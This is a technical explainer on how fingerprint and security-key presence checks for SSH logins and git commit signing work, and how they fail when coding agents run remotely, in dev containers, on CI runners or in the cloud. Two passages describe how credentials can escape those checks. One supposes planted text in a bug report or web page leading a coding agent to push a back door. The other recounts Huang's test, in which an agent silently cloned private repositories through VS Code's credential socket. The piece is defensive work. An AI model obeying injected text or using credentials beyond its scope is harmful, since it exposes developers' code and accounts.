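# Fingerprint and security-key checks when coding agents run remotely, in containers or unattended

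## What a fingerprint or security-key prompt proves

A presence check requires a person to make a physical gesture, such as touching a laptop's fingerprint reader, clicking a button on a watch or touching a USB security key, before a program uses a credential. Software developers use these checks to protect the keys they need to log in to servers, publish code and sign their changes. An intruder who has broken into the laptop over the internet cannot make the gesture. Coding agents, which use a language model to edit code and run commands, cannot make it either, but they need the developer's keys for much of their work.

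Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to fix a bug. The agent edits two files, runs the tests and then uses two commands in git, the program most software projects use to keep their history. `git commit` records the change on the laptop, and `git push` sends it to a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab, where colleagues can see it. The developer signs every commit so that others can check where it came from, and connects to the hosting service over SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections. The signature and the login both use the same key pair. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key, which the developer has uploaded to the hosting service, can check them.

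### The path of a signature request

The private half sits in an authenticator, which is hardware that signs with the key only when its conditions are met. *OpenSSH + FIDO workshop* (Alvarez and Hills, 2026) distinguishes roaming authenticators, such as a USB security key, from those built into a laptop or phone, such as Touch ID and Windows Hello. FIDO is the industry standard that most of this hardware follows. The developer in the example uses a USB key, but a laptop's own chip can also serve as the authenticator. *Laptops all have built-in security tokens these days* (Andrew Helwer, 2026) describes how its author signed and pushed the post itself with a key in a MacBook's secure chip, behind a thumbprint prompt.

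When the coding agent runs `git commit`, git assembles the commit and starts ssh-keygen, OpenSSH's key tool. According to Arch Linux's *ssh-keygen* manual page, the tool needs only the public key if an SSH agent can supply the signature. An SSH agent is a local program that answers signature requests so that other programs never read the private key. Here the SSH agent itself holds only a key handle, a string of bytes that the USB security key produced when the developer created the signing key. The SSH agent sends the handle and a digest of the commit to the security key, whose light starts to flash. When the developer touches it, the security key combines the handle with a secret that never leaves the device, derives the private key and signs. The signature goes back through the SSH agent and ssh-keygen to git, which writes it into the commit.

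`git push` triggers a second signing request. Git starts ssh, which has to sign something to log in to the hosting service. The request goes through the same SSH agent to the same device, the light flashes again, and the developer touches the device again. GitHub's rule, set out in *Security keys are now supported for SSH Git operations* (2021), is that every push, fetch or pull requires its own tap. Signed commits require taps too. Helwer stopped using a security key with a fingerprint reader because reordering a long series of commits meant signing each one again, and the reader failed too often to get through dozens in a row.

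The touch supplies user presence, which is evidence that someone was at the device. User verification is stronger because the authenticator has confirmed a particular person by a PIN or a biometric. A fingerprint reader on the security key provides both at once. Under the FIDO Alliance's current protocol between computers and authenticators (2026), a PIN typed on the laptop's keyboard counts as verification but not as presence when the key is on USB, so the key still has to collect a touch. This makes sense because malware that had recorded the PIN could send it again with nobody in the room.

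### What the signature covers

OpenSSH's format description sets out the bytes that the hardware signs:

`SHA256(application) | flags | counter | extensions | SHA256(message)`

The SHA256 hash function reduces data of any length to a 32-byte digest. SSH has no extensions so far, so the signed data is 69 bytes long: 32 for the hash of the application, one for the flags, four for the counter and 32 for the hash of the message. The application is a label, normally "ssh:", that prevents a signature made for SSH from also working as a website login. The counter only increases, so a service that sees many logins could use it to detect two copies of the same key in use. The flags byte records the gesture, with its lowest bit standing for user presence and the bit worth four for user verification.

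The laptop sends the flags and the counter to the server with the signature. The server knows the application label from the public key and computes the message digest itself, so it can rebuild the 69 bytes and check the signature against them. If malware on the laptop flipped the presence bit from 0 to 1, the rebuilt bytes would differ from the signed ones and the login would fail.

What a touch proves depends largely on the message being signed. For a commit, the message is essentially a digest of the commit with the label "git" attached, so the signature ties the touch to an exact state of the files and the history behind them. For a push, the message contains an identifier of the connection, the account name, the public key and a few protocol fields. It doesn't include the repository, the branch or the commits that the coding agent is about to send. Once the login has succeeded, the client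 can send whatever the account allows.

So the tap that seems to be required for each remote operation is actually required for each connection. In a GitHub Community thread about having to touch the key constantly, one participant suggested keeping the SSH session open as a workaround. OpenSSH's server lets multiple sessions share one connection, up to ten by default, according to the *sshd_config(5)* manual.

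### Who enforces the touch

The presence bit protects nothing unless the verifier checks it, because authenticators can sign without a touch when software requests it. The FIDO protocol uses this to find out whether a credential is on a device. The computer requests a signature with presence switched off, and if the credential is there, the device returns a valid signature with the presence bit set to 0.

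OpenSSH's server rejects signatures made without a touch by default. An account owner can allow them for one key by putting `no-touch-required` before that key in the `authorized_keys` file, and OpenBSD's manual gives an example. An administrator can override all such exceptions with the server setting `touch-required`. The `verify-required` option, which can apply to one key or the whole server, requires signatures to have the verification bit set.

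ssh-keygen accepts two of the same option names when a developer creates a key, but their effects differ. At creation, `no-touch-required` only stops the developer's own software from asking for a touch, and a server with default settings will then reject the login. With `verify-required`, ssh-keygen also asks the authenticator to protect the credential, and the hardware then requires a PIN or biometric regardless of the server's settings. Ribisch (2025), in *verify-required*, had suspected on the OpenSSH developers' mailing list that this option was just as weak at creation, but accepted a reply explaining the hardware protection. In August 2026, the hardware maker Token2 confirmed in *Resident SK keys lose verify-required on download* that OpenSSH drops the setting when a developer loads such a key onto a new machine. The key then fails safely, because OpenSSH no longer asks for verification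 and the authenticator skips the credential.

On a hosting service, the developer can't edit the server's files, so the service decides which checks to require. GitHub considered the convenience of keys that sign without a touch, but refuses them because it wanted both presence and intention. GitLab seems to refuse them too. In GitLab's *Allow authorized_keys options*, a user complained that the service always rejected a no-touch key and had no place to enter either `authorized_keys` option. Another user asked GitLab to add `touch-required` and `verify-required` to its own SSH server, which lacked them. Bitbucket Data Center has accepted FIDO keys since version 8.13, according to Atlassian's *FIDO2 based SSH keys (ecdsa-sk and ed25519-sk) don't work in Bitbucket*, but support for the key type doesn't show which flags a service requires. On GitLab, at least, a developer who wants a PIN on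 every push has to rely on the authenticator to require it.

A good commit signature in git's output doesn't show that anyone touched the security key, and other verifiers may treat the same signature differently. The GitLab bug report *SSH commit signatures from -sk keys with no-touch-required option are marked 'Unverified'* includes test commits from May 2025 that a user signed with keys that don't require a touch. Git reported the signatures as good, but GitLab labelled the commits "Unverified".

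Servers also do not always check what their operators assume they check. Until May 2026, Go's *ssh* library, which programmers use to build SSH servers, did not check the presence bit. The security firm NCC Group found the fault in an audit, and OSV's *CVE-2026-39831* (2026) rates it 9.1 out of 10, critical. If a server used the old library, malware could have obtained a signature from a plugged-in key without anyone touching it, then used that signature to log in.

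The server also does not check that a key came from a hardware authenticator. An authenticator can supply an attestation when it creates a key, a signed statement that shows at least its manufacturer and batch, but OpenSSH discards it by default to protect privacy. The hosting service receives only a public key of the right type and, later, a flag. A program that imitated an authenticator could generate such a key and set the flag itself. This would not let a thief use an existing hardware key, but an employer who needs to know that a key requires a touch has to collect the attestation when the developer creates the key.

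### Key files, tokens and hardware keys

Despite these gaps, the alternatives on a developer's disk are much easier to steal. An ordinary SSH private key is a file, and malware running under the developer's account can copy it. A passphrase gives only limited protection because, as Alvarez and Hills note, the thief can try to guess it offline. If the developer has already unlocked the key into an SSH agent, the malware can request any number of signatures without stealing the key.

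An access token for the hosting service is a bearer token, a secret that works for whoever holds it. The client sends the token itself, whereas an SSH client sends a signature. Any program that reads the token from a settings file or log can use it from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it.

With an authenticator, the file on disk is only a handle to the private key. Helwer published two such files in full to demonstrate this, and GitHub calls a stolen one useless without the device. Eight wrong PINs lock the key. In *Securing SSH Authentication with FIDO2 Security Keys*, the manufacturer Yubico concludes that attackers on a compromised workstation cannot use the keys without the owner's explicit physical approval. The owner does have to act physically, but that doesn't prove they approved the particular request. Malware running as the developer can send its own request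 to the SSH agent at any moment, and the key will flash as it always does. (Agent forwarding, which Yubico advises against unless necessary, lets a remote machine do this too.) The malware still can't sign unnoticed, or take the key and sign later.

Some fingerprint prompts look much the same but prove less. 1Password, a password manager, has an SSH agent that can ask for Touch ID, an Apple Watch or Windows Hello before it uses a key from its vault. These are ordinary SSH keys whose signatures have no flags byte, so the server cannot tell whether anyone touched anything, and `touch-required` has no effect on them. The check is only as strong as the program that runs it. The user chooses how often the prompt appears, which is why one participant in the GitHub thread had moved to 1Password.

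### What the check assumes

In the example, the developer, the laptop and the key are all on one desk, so it is easy to overlook how many assumptions the check relies on.

The process that wants the signature must be able to reach the authenticator. According to GitHub's *About SSH*, the key has to be attached to the computer when it is used. An attached key may still be unreachable. Yubico warns that OpenSSH inside WSL2, the Linux environment within Windows, cannot reach a USB key directly, and that the OpenSSH bundled with macOS lacks the code to use one. Helwer's first attempt to sign a commit failed with a "device not found?" error even though the chip was inside the same laptop. Routing the request through the SSH agent fixed the problem.

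The user also has to know that the key is waiting for a touch. When ssh talks to the key directly, it prints a line in the terminal. A user told the OpenSSH mailing list in December 2025 that when ssh goes through an SSH agent, the terminal shows nothing and the connection appears to hang. In *Confirm user presence via ssh-agent protocol?*, the OpenSSH developer Miller (2025) replied that the SSH agent can signal through a separate prompt program, but that a message in the terminal would be hard to fit into the protocol. A developer at the desk may still notice the key flashing, but a coding agent has only the terminal output, so it can't tell the developer that the key is waiting. Logins that require a PIN can fail outright. Launchpad's *FIDO2 user verification impossible when using the ssh agent* records a key that worked without the SSH agent, with a PIN prompt and then a touch. Through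 the SSH agent, the same login failed instantly and the key never lit up.

The person also has to respond quickly. Each authenticator sets its own time limit for a touch. The FIDO Alliance requires at least ten seconds and describes thirty as reasonable. OpenSSH's server closes the connection after 120 seconds by default if the login has not succeeded. Those limits suit someone who has just typed `git push`. A coding agent may take four minutes or forty to reach its push, and by then the developer may have left the desk.

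### Presence without intent

Even then, the touch does not show that the person understood or wanted this particular action. The FIDO Alliance says that a gesture establishes presence, and that it may count as consent only if the system shows a particular prompt with it. A typical USB key has no screen. The line that ssh prints begins "Confirm user presence for key" and identifies the key, but not the repository or the command. Helwer observes that people become conditioned to press whenever the light flashes, and doubts that anyone in the middle of a run of signatures would notice an extra flash. A coding agent that commits in small steps produces such runs.

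The commit signature at least records what the developer vouched for, whether or not they read it, while the push signature shows only that somebody was present. If text planted in the bug report had misled the coding agent into pushing a back door, the same program would have sent the request through the same SSH agent, the security key would have flashed in the same way, and the hosting service would have received a valid signature with the presence bit set.

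## How the prompt is lost over SSH, in containers, on CI runners and in the cloud

When the developer works at their desk, `git commit` and `git push` succeed because the coding agent, the SSH agent, the authenticator and the developer are all in one place. Remote work separates them. If the developer leaves, the prompt still appears, but on a screen nobody is watching. If the coding agent runs on another machine or in a container, its signature requests may never reach the authenticator, and then no prompt appears anywhere.

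### Over SSH and screen sharing

When a developer uses a laptop at home to connect over SSH to an office Mac where the coding agent is running, the fingerprint prompt opens on the office Mac's screen because every program involved in signing runs there. The authenticator works and the software can reach it, but the developer isn't next to it to approve the request.

A 1Password user described this situation in the forum thread *SSH Agent Forwarding* (2022). The user had 1Password's SSH agent on two Macs and sometimes logged in to the work Mac from the personal one to run `git push`. The push failed with the message "agent refused operation" (meaning the SSH agent), and GitHub then denied access. The user thought the fingerprint prompt disappeared as soon as it opened because the work Mac was locked with its display asleep. Another participant had similar trouble with a Linux desktop that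 they could not unlock remotely.

The user tried agent forwarding, which should help because it makes the SSH agent on the developer's laptop reachable from the remote Mac, but seemed to get the same error. Other participants concluded that the likely reason was the `IdentityAgent` setting, which many 1Password users put in their SSH configuration. It overrides `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, the environment variable programs use to find a forwarded SSH agent, so ssh on the remote Mac uses the locked SSH agent instead of the forwarded one.

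1Password's documentation has a rule that applies `IdentityAgent` only outside SSH sessions. In *Agent forwarding in VS Code* (2025), a user reported that the rule works in an ordinary terminal but not in VS Code's built-in terminal, because VS Code doesn't set the variable that the rule checks. A coding agent running commands there would send its SSH key requests to the unattended machine even though the developer had set up forwarding.

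Developers can use screen sharing to answer a prompt on the remote machine if it only requires typing or clicking. In *VSC Remote SSH Host With Terminal* (2022), a user got past 1Password prompts on the remote machine by connecting with VNC, a screen-sharing system. This can't work for a fingerprint reader or a USB key, because someone must touch the device.

### In a dev container

A dev container can lose the prompt even when it runs on the developer's own laptop with the security key nearby. The developer is present, but the process that needs the signature can't reach the authenticator because the container is a separate Linux environment. It has no access to the laptop's secure chip, and it can use the laptop's USB devices only if the developer attaches them to it.

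A container usually reaches the developer's SSH agent through a forwarded socket, the endpoint on which the agent listens and exchanges data with other programs. According to Microsoft's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*, if a local SSH agent is running, VS Code automatically forwards it into the container. VS Code also copies in the developer's git configuration file. When forwarding works, git in the container sends its request through the socket to the laptop, the security key flashes, and the developer touches it as usual.

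The forwarding breaks in several places. Cursor, a code editor derived from VS Code with a built-in coding agent, has its own extension for dev containers. In spring 2026, AndyO reported in *SSH forwarding doesn't work with dev containers on Windows* that the container had no socket path, although the same container worked in VS Code. *SSH Agent Forwarding broken* reported that Google's editor Antigravity set the path but never created the socket.

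A socket can also exist and respond but offer no keys. A Cursor user on Linux reported this with a July 2025 version in *SSH Forwarding broken in new Dev Containers extension*, after confirming that the keys were loaded on the host and that the same configuration worked in VS Code. Another user reported the same symptom in June 2026 in *SSH forwarding doesn’t work with dev containers*, and Cursor's staff called it a known issue with no date for a fix. That user later blamed a setup routine they had forgotten, so the 2025 report is better evidence of a fault in Cursor.

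To sign a commit with an SSH key, git needs to read the public key as well as have a working socket. Its configuration usually gives the key's location as a file on the laptop, so the copied configuration may point to a file that the container doesn't have. Developers who sign with GPG, an older signing program with its own agent, need that agent forwarded too. After mintuhouse reported failing signatures in September 2025 (*Gpg agent forwarding is broken in dev containers*), Cursor's staff replied that their extension doesn't forward GPG credentials.

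Some coding agents run in a sandbox on the laptop, which restricts the files and connections their commands can use, with much the same effect on signing. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists the failures that an open-source project found while sandboxing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On Linux, recent versions of the sandbox stop commands from opening any local socket, so permission to read the SSH agent's socket file isn't enough. On macOS, the developer has to grant permission to connect to the socket as well as to read it. In both cases, the key is plugged in and works in the developer's own terminal.

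### On a CI runner and in the cloud

When a project's automation starts a coding agent on a CI runner, for example to fix a test that failed overnight, the agent can edit the files, but when it reaches `git commit` there is no fingerprint reader and nobody there to respond. An organisation could plug a security key into a runner it owns, but the key would flash in the server room until it timed out. A key that signs without a touch wouldn't work for pushing to GitHub, which refuses such keys. Jobs that push usually use a key file or a token that doesn't require a gesture.

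The same problem affects passwords. If git needs a password for an HTTPS connection and has none stored, it has to ask someone. According to the manual page *gitcredentials(7)*, git first runs the program named in the environment variable `GIT_ASKPASS`, then tries two other settings, and finally prompts on the terminal. On a runner, none of these reaches a person. *Using and Configuring GIT_ASKPASS in VS Code*, from Coder, which sells software for hosting development environments, describes a narrower case. VS Code's askpass program needs somebody to log in through the editor, so it can't supply a password while a workspace is still starting up.

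A cloud agent runs on a machine with no connection to the developer's own setup. Anthropic's documentation says that each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine with a new clone of the repository, without anything the developer has installed or configured only on their own computer. The missing pieces include the SSH agent, the route to the authenticator and the personal git settings that turn on commit signing. Without those settings, git doesn't request a signature, and `git commit` produces an unsigned commit without reporting an error unless the provider adds its own signing. The developer can't forward an SSH agent either, because users get no shell on the machine. The push can still work because the provider arranges separate access to the repository.

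Claude Code's Remote Control feature connects the same web and mobile apps to a session on the developer's own computer. A developer on a phone could easily confuse this with a cloud session. A cloud session has no fingerprint prompt, but with Remote Control the prompt opens on the developer's computer.

### Refused, waiting or silently successful

In all these settings, an operation that needs the developer's credential can fail with a refusal, wait for a gesture that nobody makes, or succeed without prompting anyone.

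A refusal is the easiest outcome to handle. The key stays protected, the edited files stay on the disk and the coding agent has an error message to report. The locked Mac and most of the broken containers failed this way. But the developer has to finish the work. In *Agent cannot run git push or other authenticated commands*, a Cursor user complained in February 2026 that the coding agent's shell couldn't use the SSH keys, stored passwords or GitHub login that worked in the user's own terminal. The user had to copy each command and run it by hand.

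A command that hangs is harder to diagnose because it may not print an error. According to Apache Magpie's guide, a `git pull` that hangs without an error is usually waiting for someone to touch a security key to log in. In *Git push in agent stuck*, a user of Cursor's command-line coding agent reported in October 2025 that a push hung forever because the password prompt never appeared. The coding agent may not wait indefinitely. Claude Code waits two minutes for a command by default, then moves it to the background, where it can run for up to 30 more minutes.

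A security key usually times out much sooner, and the request then fails. In Apache Magpie's setup this takes about 15 seconds and produces the message "agent refused operation", which the locked Mac also produced. The time before the failure is therefore a better clue to the cause than the wording. If the request never reached the key, git fails in well under a second.

| Terminal output | When | Cause | Reported in |
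|---|---|---|---|
| "Could not open a connection to your authentication agent" | At once | The container has no socket path | AndyO |
| "Error connecting to agent: No such file or directory" | At once | The path exists but the socket doesn't | *SSH Agent Forwarding broken* |
| "Error connecting to agent: Operation not permitted" | At once | The sandbox blocks the socket | Apache Magpie |
| "The agent has no identities" | At once | The socket responds but offers no keys | *SSH Forwarding broken in new Dev Containers extension* |
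| "Couldn't load public key" | At once | Git can't read the public-key file | Apache Magpie |
| "agent refused operation" | At once | The Mac is locked (the user's explanation) | *SSH Agent Forwarding* |
| "agent refused operation" | After about 15 seconds | Nobody touched the key | Apache Magpie |

Some hangs come from software faults rather than a missing touch or fingerprint. In *SSH agent forwarding hangs in devcontainers on Windows*, a Cursor user found in February 2026 that even listing the available keys from inside a container never finished. The user traced this to the program that connects the container's socket to the SSH agent on Windows. Before passing on any data, the program tried to read from the agent's connection as if it were an ordinary file. An SSH agent sends nothing until it receives a request, so each side waited for the other. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault.

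One 1Password user's clone hung in a container, and no Touch ID prompt appeared. The replies in *Visual Studio Code remote development server and 1Password ssh config* show that this happened because VS Code had forwarded the SSH agent but not the custom server name defined in the user's SSH configuration.

In *Broken SSH_AUTH_SOCK*, a Cursor user on Windows saw a 60-second pause before the server's first response. Cursor's staff thought ssh was probably waiting for one login method to time out before trying another. If so, a push that succeeds after a long pause may have used a different credential from the one the developer meant to protect.

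A push can also succeed without a prompt by design. Microsoft's guide for dev containers says that if a developer uses HTTPS to connect to repositories and has a credential helper on the laptop, the container can use the same credentials with no further setup. A credential helper is a program that stores usernames, passwords and tokens and supplies them when git needs them. A coding agent in such a container can run `git push` over HTTPS without a prompt. The presence check on the SSH key still works, but the push doesn't use that key.

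### Huang's test of a VS Code connection

*If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (Huang, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of silent success. Gabriel Huang ran OpenClaw, a coding agent that takes instructions over WhatsApp, around the clock on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Huang gave the agent a GitHub token limited to the repository it was supposed to work on. Huang also wrote and debugged code on the same Pi through VS Code's Remote-SSH extension, with SSH agent forwarding turned off for that connection.

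On 2 February 2026, Huang connected with VS Code and started a long-running program inside tmux, which keeps a terminal session alive after the user disconnects. Huang then disconnected VS Code and asked OpenClaw over WhatsApp to restart the program in the tmux session, which it did.

Next, Huang asked OpenClaw to clone an unrelated private repository from that session. The clone failed. The error output showed that git had tried to use the socket `vscode-git-e044a21268.sock`, that nothing had accepted the connection, and that the GitHub login had then failed.

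Later, Huang reconnected VS Code to the Pi to debug other code and sent OpenClaw the same request. This time the clone succeeded, and OpenClaw listed the repository's files, including one named `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`. Huang had not changed a setting, provided a credential or approved anything in between.

The evidence for the cause is strong, although it comes from one run on one machine. The socket appears by name in the failed attempt, and the VS Code log shows an empty `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which supports Huang's conclusion that SSH agent forwarding was not involved.

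Huang calls the program behind the socket a credential helper, but git's term is an askpass program, which git runs to ask the user for a password. VS Code sets `GIT_ASKPASS` to its own small script, which passes git's prompt through the socket to the editor. The tmux session had presumably inherited these settings because Huang started it from VS Code. They pointed to a dead socket while VS Code was disconnected and to a live one when it reconnected.

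An undated copy of Microsoft's code for this feature shows why no prompt appeared. When git requests a username, VS Code tries its registered sign-in providers, which are components that can supply a login for a website. If one returns credentials, VS Code sends git the username and keeps the password for up to 60 seconds so it can answer git's next request. It opens an input box only if no provider returns credentials. The request includes the text of git's question and the host's address but not which program is asking or why, so a developer typing in a terminal and a coding agent in a forgotten tmux session look the same to VS Code.

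Huang attributes the access to being logged in to GitHub Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The code accepts any registered provider and contains no reference to Copilot, so the login probably mattered because it left VS Code signed in to GitHub. Many developers use this feature without knowing it exists. moonlitpath noticed that git in VS Code's terminal had never required a key on GitHub, and investigated why in *How VSCode Secretly Handles Git Authentication (And I Reverse Engineered It)* (2026).

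The narrow token was supposed to limit the damage if something misled OpenClaw, but it did so only while VS Code was disconnected. Huang tested reading rather than pushing, and asked for the clone deliberately. But malicious instructions in a web page or bug report could lead OpenClaw to attempt the same clone, which would succeed if the developer was connected at the time.

The same kind of socket can also fail. In *Git Credential Helper in Dev Container*, a Cursor user was signed in to GitHub, but the editor's socket in the container refused connections. Git fell back to a password prompt, but it had no terminal to display the prompt in, so it stopped.

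Huang's most thorough remedy is to keep long-running coding agents on a different machine from the one the developer connects to. Signing out of Copilot on the shared machine also helps, but the developer then can't use Copilot there. For code-server, a version of VS Code that runs in a browser, Coder recommends turning the feature off with two VS Code settings, `git.useIntegratedAskPass` and `github.gitAuthentication`. Huang didn't try these settings, so a developer who relies on them over Remote-SSH would need to repeat the clone test to check that they work.

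VS Code probably still behaves this way. Coder's article, updated in June 2026, treats the built-in askpass program as current. The notes for version 1.145, released on 4 November 2026 and collected in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, list no change to that program.

Microsoft fixed two flaws in the meantime that sound related, but neither fix is good evidence that the socket now works differently. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-47282 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives version 1.128.1, from 14 July, as the fix for the earlier one. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81381* (2026) lists the later one, published on 8 September, as affecting versions before 1.136.2. Both are publicly described as "insufficiently protected credentials", with no component named. Both involve an attacker who obtains information over a network, whereas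 OpenClaw was already running on the Pi under Huang's own account.

### Distant and unavailable people

When nobody is at the machine, the developer may be reachable elsewhere or may be unavailable. A developer in a café can touch their laptop's fingerprint reader within seconds, but one who is asleep or on a flight can't, and a nightly job may have no particular person behind it. The two situations are easy to confuse because in both, the prompt at the desk goes unanswered and git prints the same error.

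If the person is away from the machine but able to respond, the request has to reach a device they have with them. Some developers already use the tablet or laptop they carry to sign commits made on a machine at home. This doesn't help if the person is asleep or otherwise unavailable, because the request expires before they respond. Someone who can't respond in time has to approve the action beforehand, approve it afterwards or let it go ahead without a fingerprint or touch.

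Which problem a developer has depends on whether a signature request can reach them and whether they are available to approve it, not just on where the agent runs. A developer may be watching a cloud agent's every step on a phone, but the machine has no way to send them the request. Forwarding can carry the request from an office Mac at night, but nobody is awake to approve it. A developer who tests forwarding from a café in the afternoon may think the problem is solved, then find the next morning that the overnight run stopped at its first commit.

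With newer tools, developers can easily move from one situation to the other without noticing. GitHub (2026) announced in June that VS Code can run coding agents on remote machines over SSH, in sessions that continue after the developer disconnects. Version 1.145 lets developers set custom schedules for recurring tasks, so a session can also begin when nobody is connected.

Suppose a developer connects to a remote machine with SSH agent forwarding on. The coding agent's first commit brings up a fingerprint prompt on the developer's laptop, and the developer approves it. The second request comes while the developer is in a meeting and goes unanswered. The developer then closes the laptop, which ends the connection and removes the forwarded socket, so the third commit fails immediately. If the developer later reconnects with VS Code, even just to read a log file, the coding agent may be able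 to clone any of the developer's private repositories over HTTPS without a prompt.

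## Sending signature requests back to the developer's own device

Agent forwarding sends a signature request over an ordinary SSH connection to a device the developer has with them. The private key stays on that device, and only the request and the signature cross the network.

### How agent forwarding works

Suppose a developer connects from a laptop to a Mac at home, where a coding agent is about to commit its work. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* defines the messages that the two computers exchange. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, published it in May 2026, but SSH programs had already used the protocol for many years.

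1. The developer connects with `ssh -A`, or has set `ForwardAgent yes` for that machine. Before the remote shell starts, the laptop's ssh asks the server on the Mac to forward the SSH agent.
2. The server creates a socket on the Mac and puts its path in the session's `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` variable.
3. The coding agent runs `git commit`. ssh-keygen connects to the socket and sends a request with the public key, the data to sign and some flags.
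4. The server opens a channel back through the SSH connection, and the laptop's ssh passes the request to the laptop's SSH agent.
5. The SSH agent asks for a fingerprint, or sends the request to a security key, which flashes. The developer responds.
6. The signature travels back along the same route, and git writes it into the commit on the Mac.

The forwarded SSH agent looks like a local one to ssh-keygen on the Mac. If a request fails, the SSH agent sends the same failure message whether it lacks the key or the user refused, so many different faults produce "agent refused operation". Miller (2022) notes in *SSH agent restriction* that OpenSSH's SSH agent records the reason only in debug logs, which are off by default.

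Pushes use the forwarded SSH agent only if the repository has an SSH address, according to GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding*. With an HTTPS address, git uses a password or token instead. Commit signing works with either address. 1Password gives a git setting that changes HTTPS addresses to SSH ones on the remote machine, and suggests that developers who switch may want to revoke HTTPS write access. Revoking it would also stop a coding agent from pushing through an editor's GitHub login, which Huang's test showed can happen silently.

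### Attaching the security key to WSL

If the coding agent runs in a guest system on the developer's own computer, the developer can connect the security key itself to that system. *Using FIDO2 (YubiKey) on WSL for SSH* (Nashed, 2026) describes how to do this for WSL2 with usbipd, a program that shares USB devices. `usbipd list` shows the key's bus ID, which was 4-1 on Nashed's computer. `usbipd bind --busid 4-1` makes the key available for sharing, and `usbipd attach --wsl --busid 4-1` connects it to Linux. OpenSSH inside WSL can then use the security key directly, without an SSH agent. Nashed used this setup to create an SSH key that requires a PIN and a touch.

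Forwarding passes on one request at a time, whereas attaching the key gives WSL access to the whole device. In Nashed's listing, the YubiKey appears in Linux as a device that can also produce one-time passwords and act as a smart card, so a coding agent with access to it could send requests to those functions too. Windows programs can't use the key until the developer detaches it. The developer also types the PIN inside WSL, where malware in the coding agent's environment could record it. With forwarding, the developer enters the PIN outside that environment.

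Attaching the security key doesn't help a developer who is away from the computer, because someone still has to touch the key there. It also doesn't work for a laptop's built-in secure chip, because the chip isn't a USB device.

### Why long-running sessions lose the connection

Ordinary forwarding works well for a person who logs in, runs a few commands and logs out. It fails for programs that keep running after the connection ends, and jmmv.dev traces the failure to the socket's path. The server makes a new socket for each connection, with a name such as `/tmp/ssh-jewlWIz1jC/agent.82204`, and deletes it when the connection ends. Each program started in the session keeps its own copy of the path. If a developer starts tmux, disconnects, reconnects with forwarding on and returns to the same tmux session, the programs in it still use the old socket's path, even though a working socket exists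 at a new one.

A coding agent that runs all day has the same problem. If the developer started it at the desk before leaving, it has the path of the local SSH agent and will keep sending signature requests there, even while the developer is connected from the café with forwarding on.

Some developers write login scripts that put the new path into tmux and its shells. According to jmmv.dev, this is bound to fail because editors and other long-running programs also have copies of the path. A better approach is to give every program a path that never changes and redirect it as connections open and close.

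### Haack's setup for Claude Code

In July 2026, the developer Phil Haack was signing commits from Claude Code sessions this way. The sessions run on a MacBook Pro at home while Haack supervises from a cheaper MacBook or an iPad. The MacBook Pro's signing key is in the Secure Enclave, Apple's secure chip, and Haack uses it through Secretive, an SSH agent for macOS. Secretive doesn't support remote approval, so Haack stopped using that key when away from the MacBook Pro. Each device has its own key, and the device Haack is using signs the commits.

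The fixed path, `~/.ssh/agent.sock`, is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to whichever SSH agent is in use. Shells, graphical programs and git all use the link, so a Claude Code session can reach an iPad that connects hours after the session started.

A short script maintains the link. When Haack logs in with forwarding on, the script points the link at the new forwarded socket. If the link is broken, the script points it back to Secretive on the Mac. The shell runs the script before every prompt as well as at login, because otherwise a shell already open at the desk could be left with a broken link after a connection ended.

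Git also has to request the right public key. A key written into git's configuration would be wrong whenever Haack changed devices. But if `user.signingkey` is empty, git runs the command in `gpg.ssh.defaultKeyCommand` each time it signs. If the link points to a forwarded SSH agent, Haack's command returns the first key that agent lists. Otherwise it returns the Mac's own key.

An earlier version saved the chosen key in a file that the shell updated at each prompt. Claude Code and graphical git programs could sign after a change of device but before the next prompt, so they used an outdated key or failed. The current command returns the text of the key, so git doesn't need a public-key file, which is one of the things that go missing in dev containers.

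When Claude Code commits, the approval request appears on the device Haack is using. On the iPad, Haack approves it with Face ID through the terminal app Blink Shell. The cheaper MacBook has no fingerprint reader, so Haack double-clicks an Apple Watch. GitHub has the public keys of all the devices and marks the commits "Verified" whichever device signed them. The signature records which device approved the commit, and if Haack loses a device, Haack needs to revoke only that device's key.

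### Where the setup can fail

The setup still needs an open connection and someone available to approve the signature. If Haack disconnects while Claude Code is working, the next commit runs the script, which points the link back to Secretive. The Touch ID prompt then appears on the machine at the desk, where nobody is present to respond.

A connection that drops without closing properly, for example because the laptop goes to sleep, is harder to handle. Haack's script checks that the forwarded socket exists, but not that anything responds at the other end, so a commit may hang until the server detects that the connection is lost. jmmv.dev describes the same problem with scripts that update a link at logout, and introduces ssh-agent-switcher, a small program that avoids it. The program listens at a fixed path, looks for sockets in `/tmp` and passes each request to one that works. OpenSSH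 (2025) moved forwarded sockets from `/tmp` to `~/.ssh/agent` in version 10.1, so a copy of the program that searches only `/tmp` would no longer find them by default.

A developer who copies the setup should test pushes separately from commits. Haack's SSH configuration for the travelling devices sets `IdentityAgent` to Secretive for every host. On the machine at home, the same line would override `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` when ssh logs in to the hosting service. Commits would still follow the link, because ssh-keygen doesn't read that configuration, but pushes would require a fingerprint at the desk. On a device with several keys, the rule of returning the first key can also select one that isn't registered with GitHub for signing, and the commit will then be signed but not "Verified".

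1Password's signing program uses a forwarded SSH agent instead of the local one if both `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and `SSH_TTY` are set. The SSH server sets `SSH_TTY` when someone opens a remote terminal. A coding agent started directly on the computer won't have that variable, so its signing requests will go to the 1Password app on that computer.

Soon after building the setup, Haack found another fault: some approval requests were again appearing on the Mac at home while Haack was elsewhere. Haack had typed `ssh macbook` in a tmux window without noticing that the window was already on that Mac. The Mac logged in to itself and forwarded its own SSH agent, and the script treated the forwarded socket as a remote device's. Requests then went through that socket straight back to Secretive on the Mac, instead of through the working socket from Haack's real remote session.

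Haack changed the SSH configuration to turn forwarding off when the destination is the machine the developer is already on. Haack also changed the script to compare the keys offered by a new socket with those in the local Secretive. If the lists match exactly, the script treats the connection as a loop.

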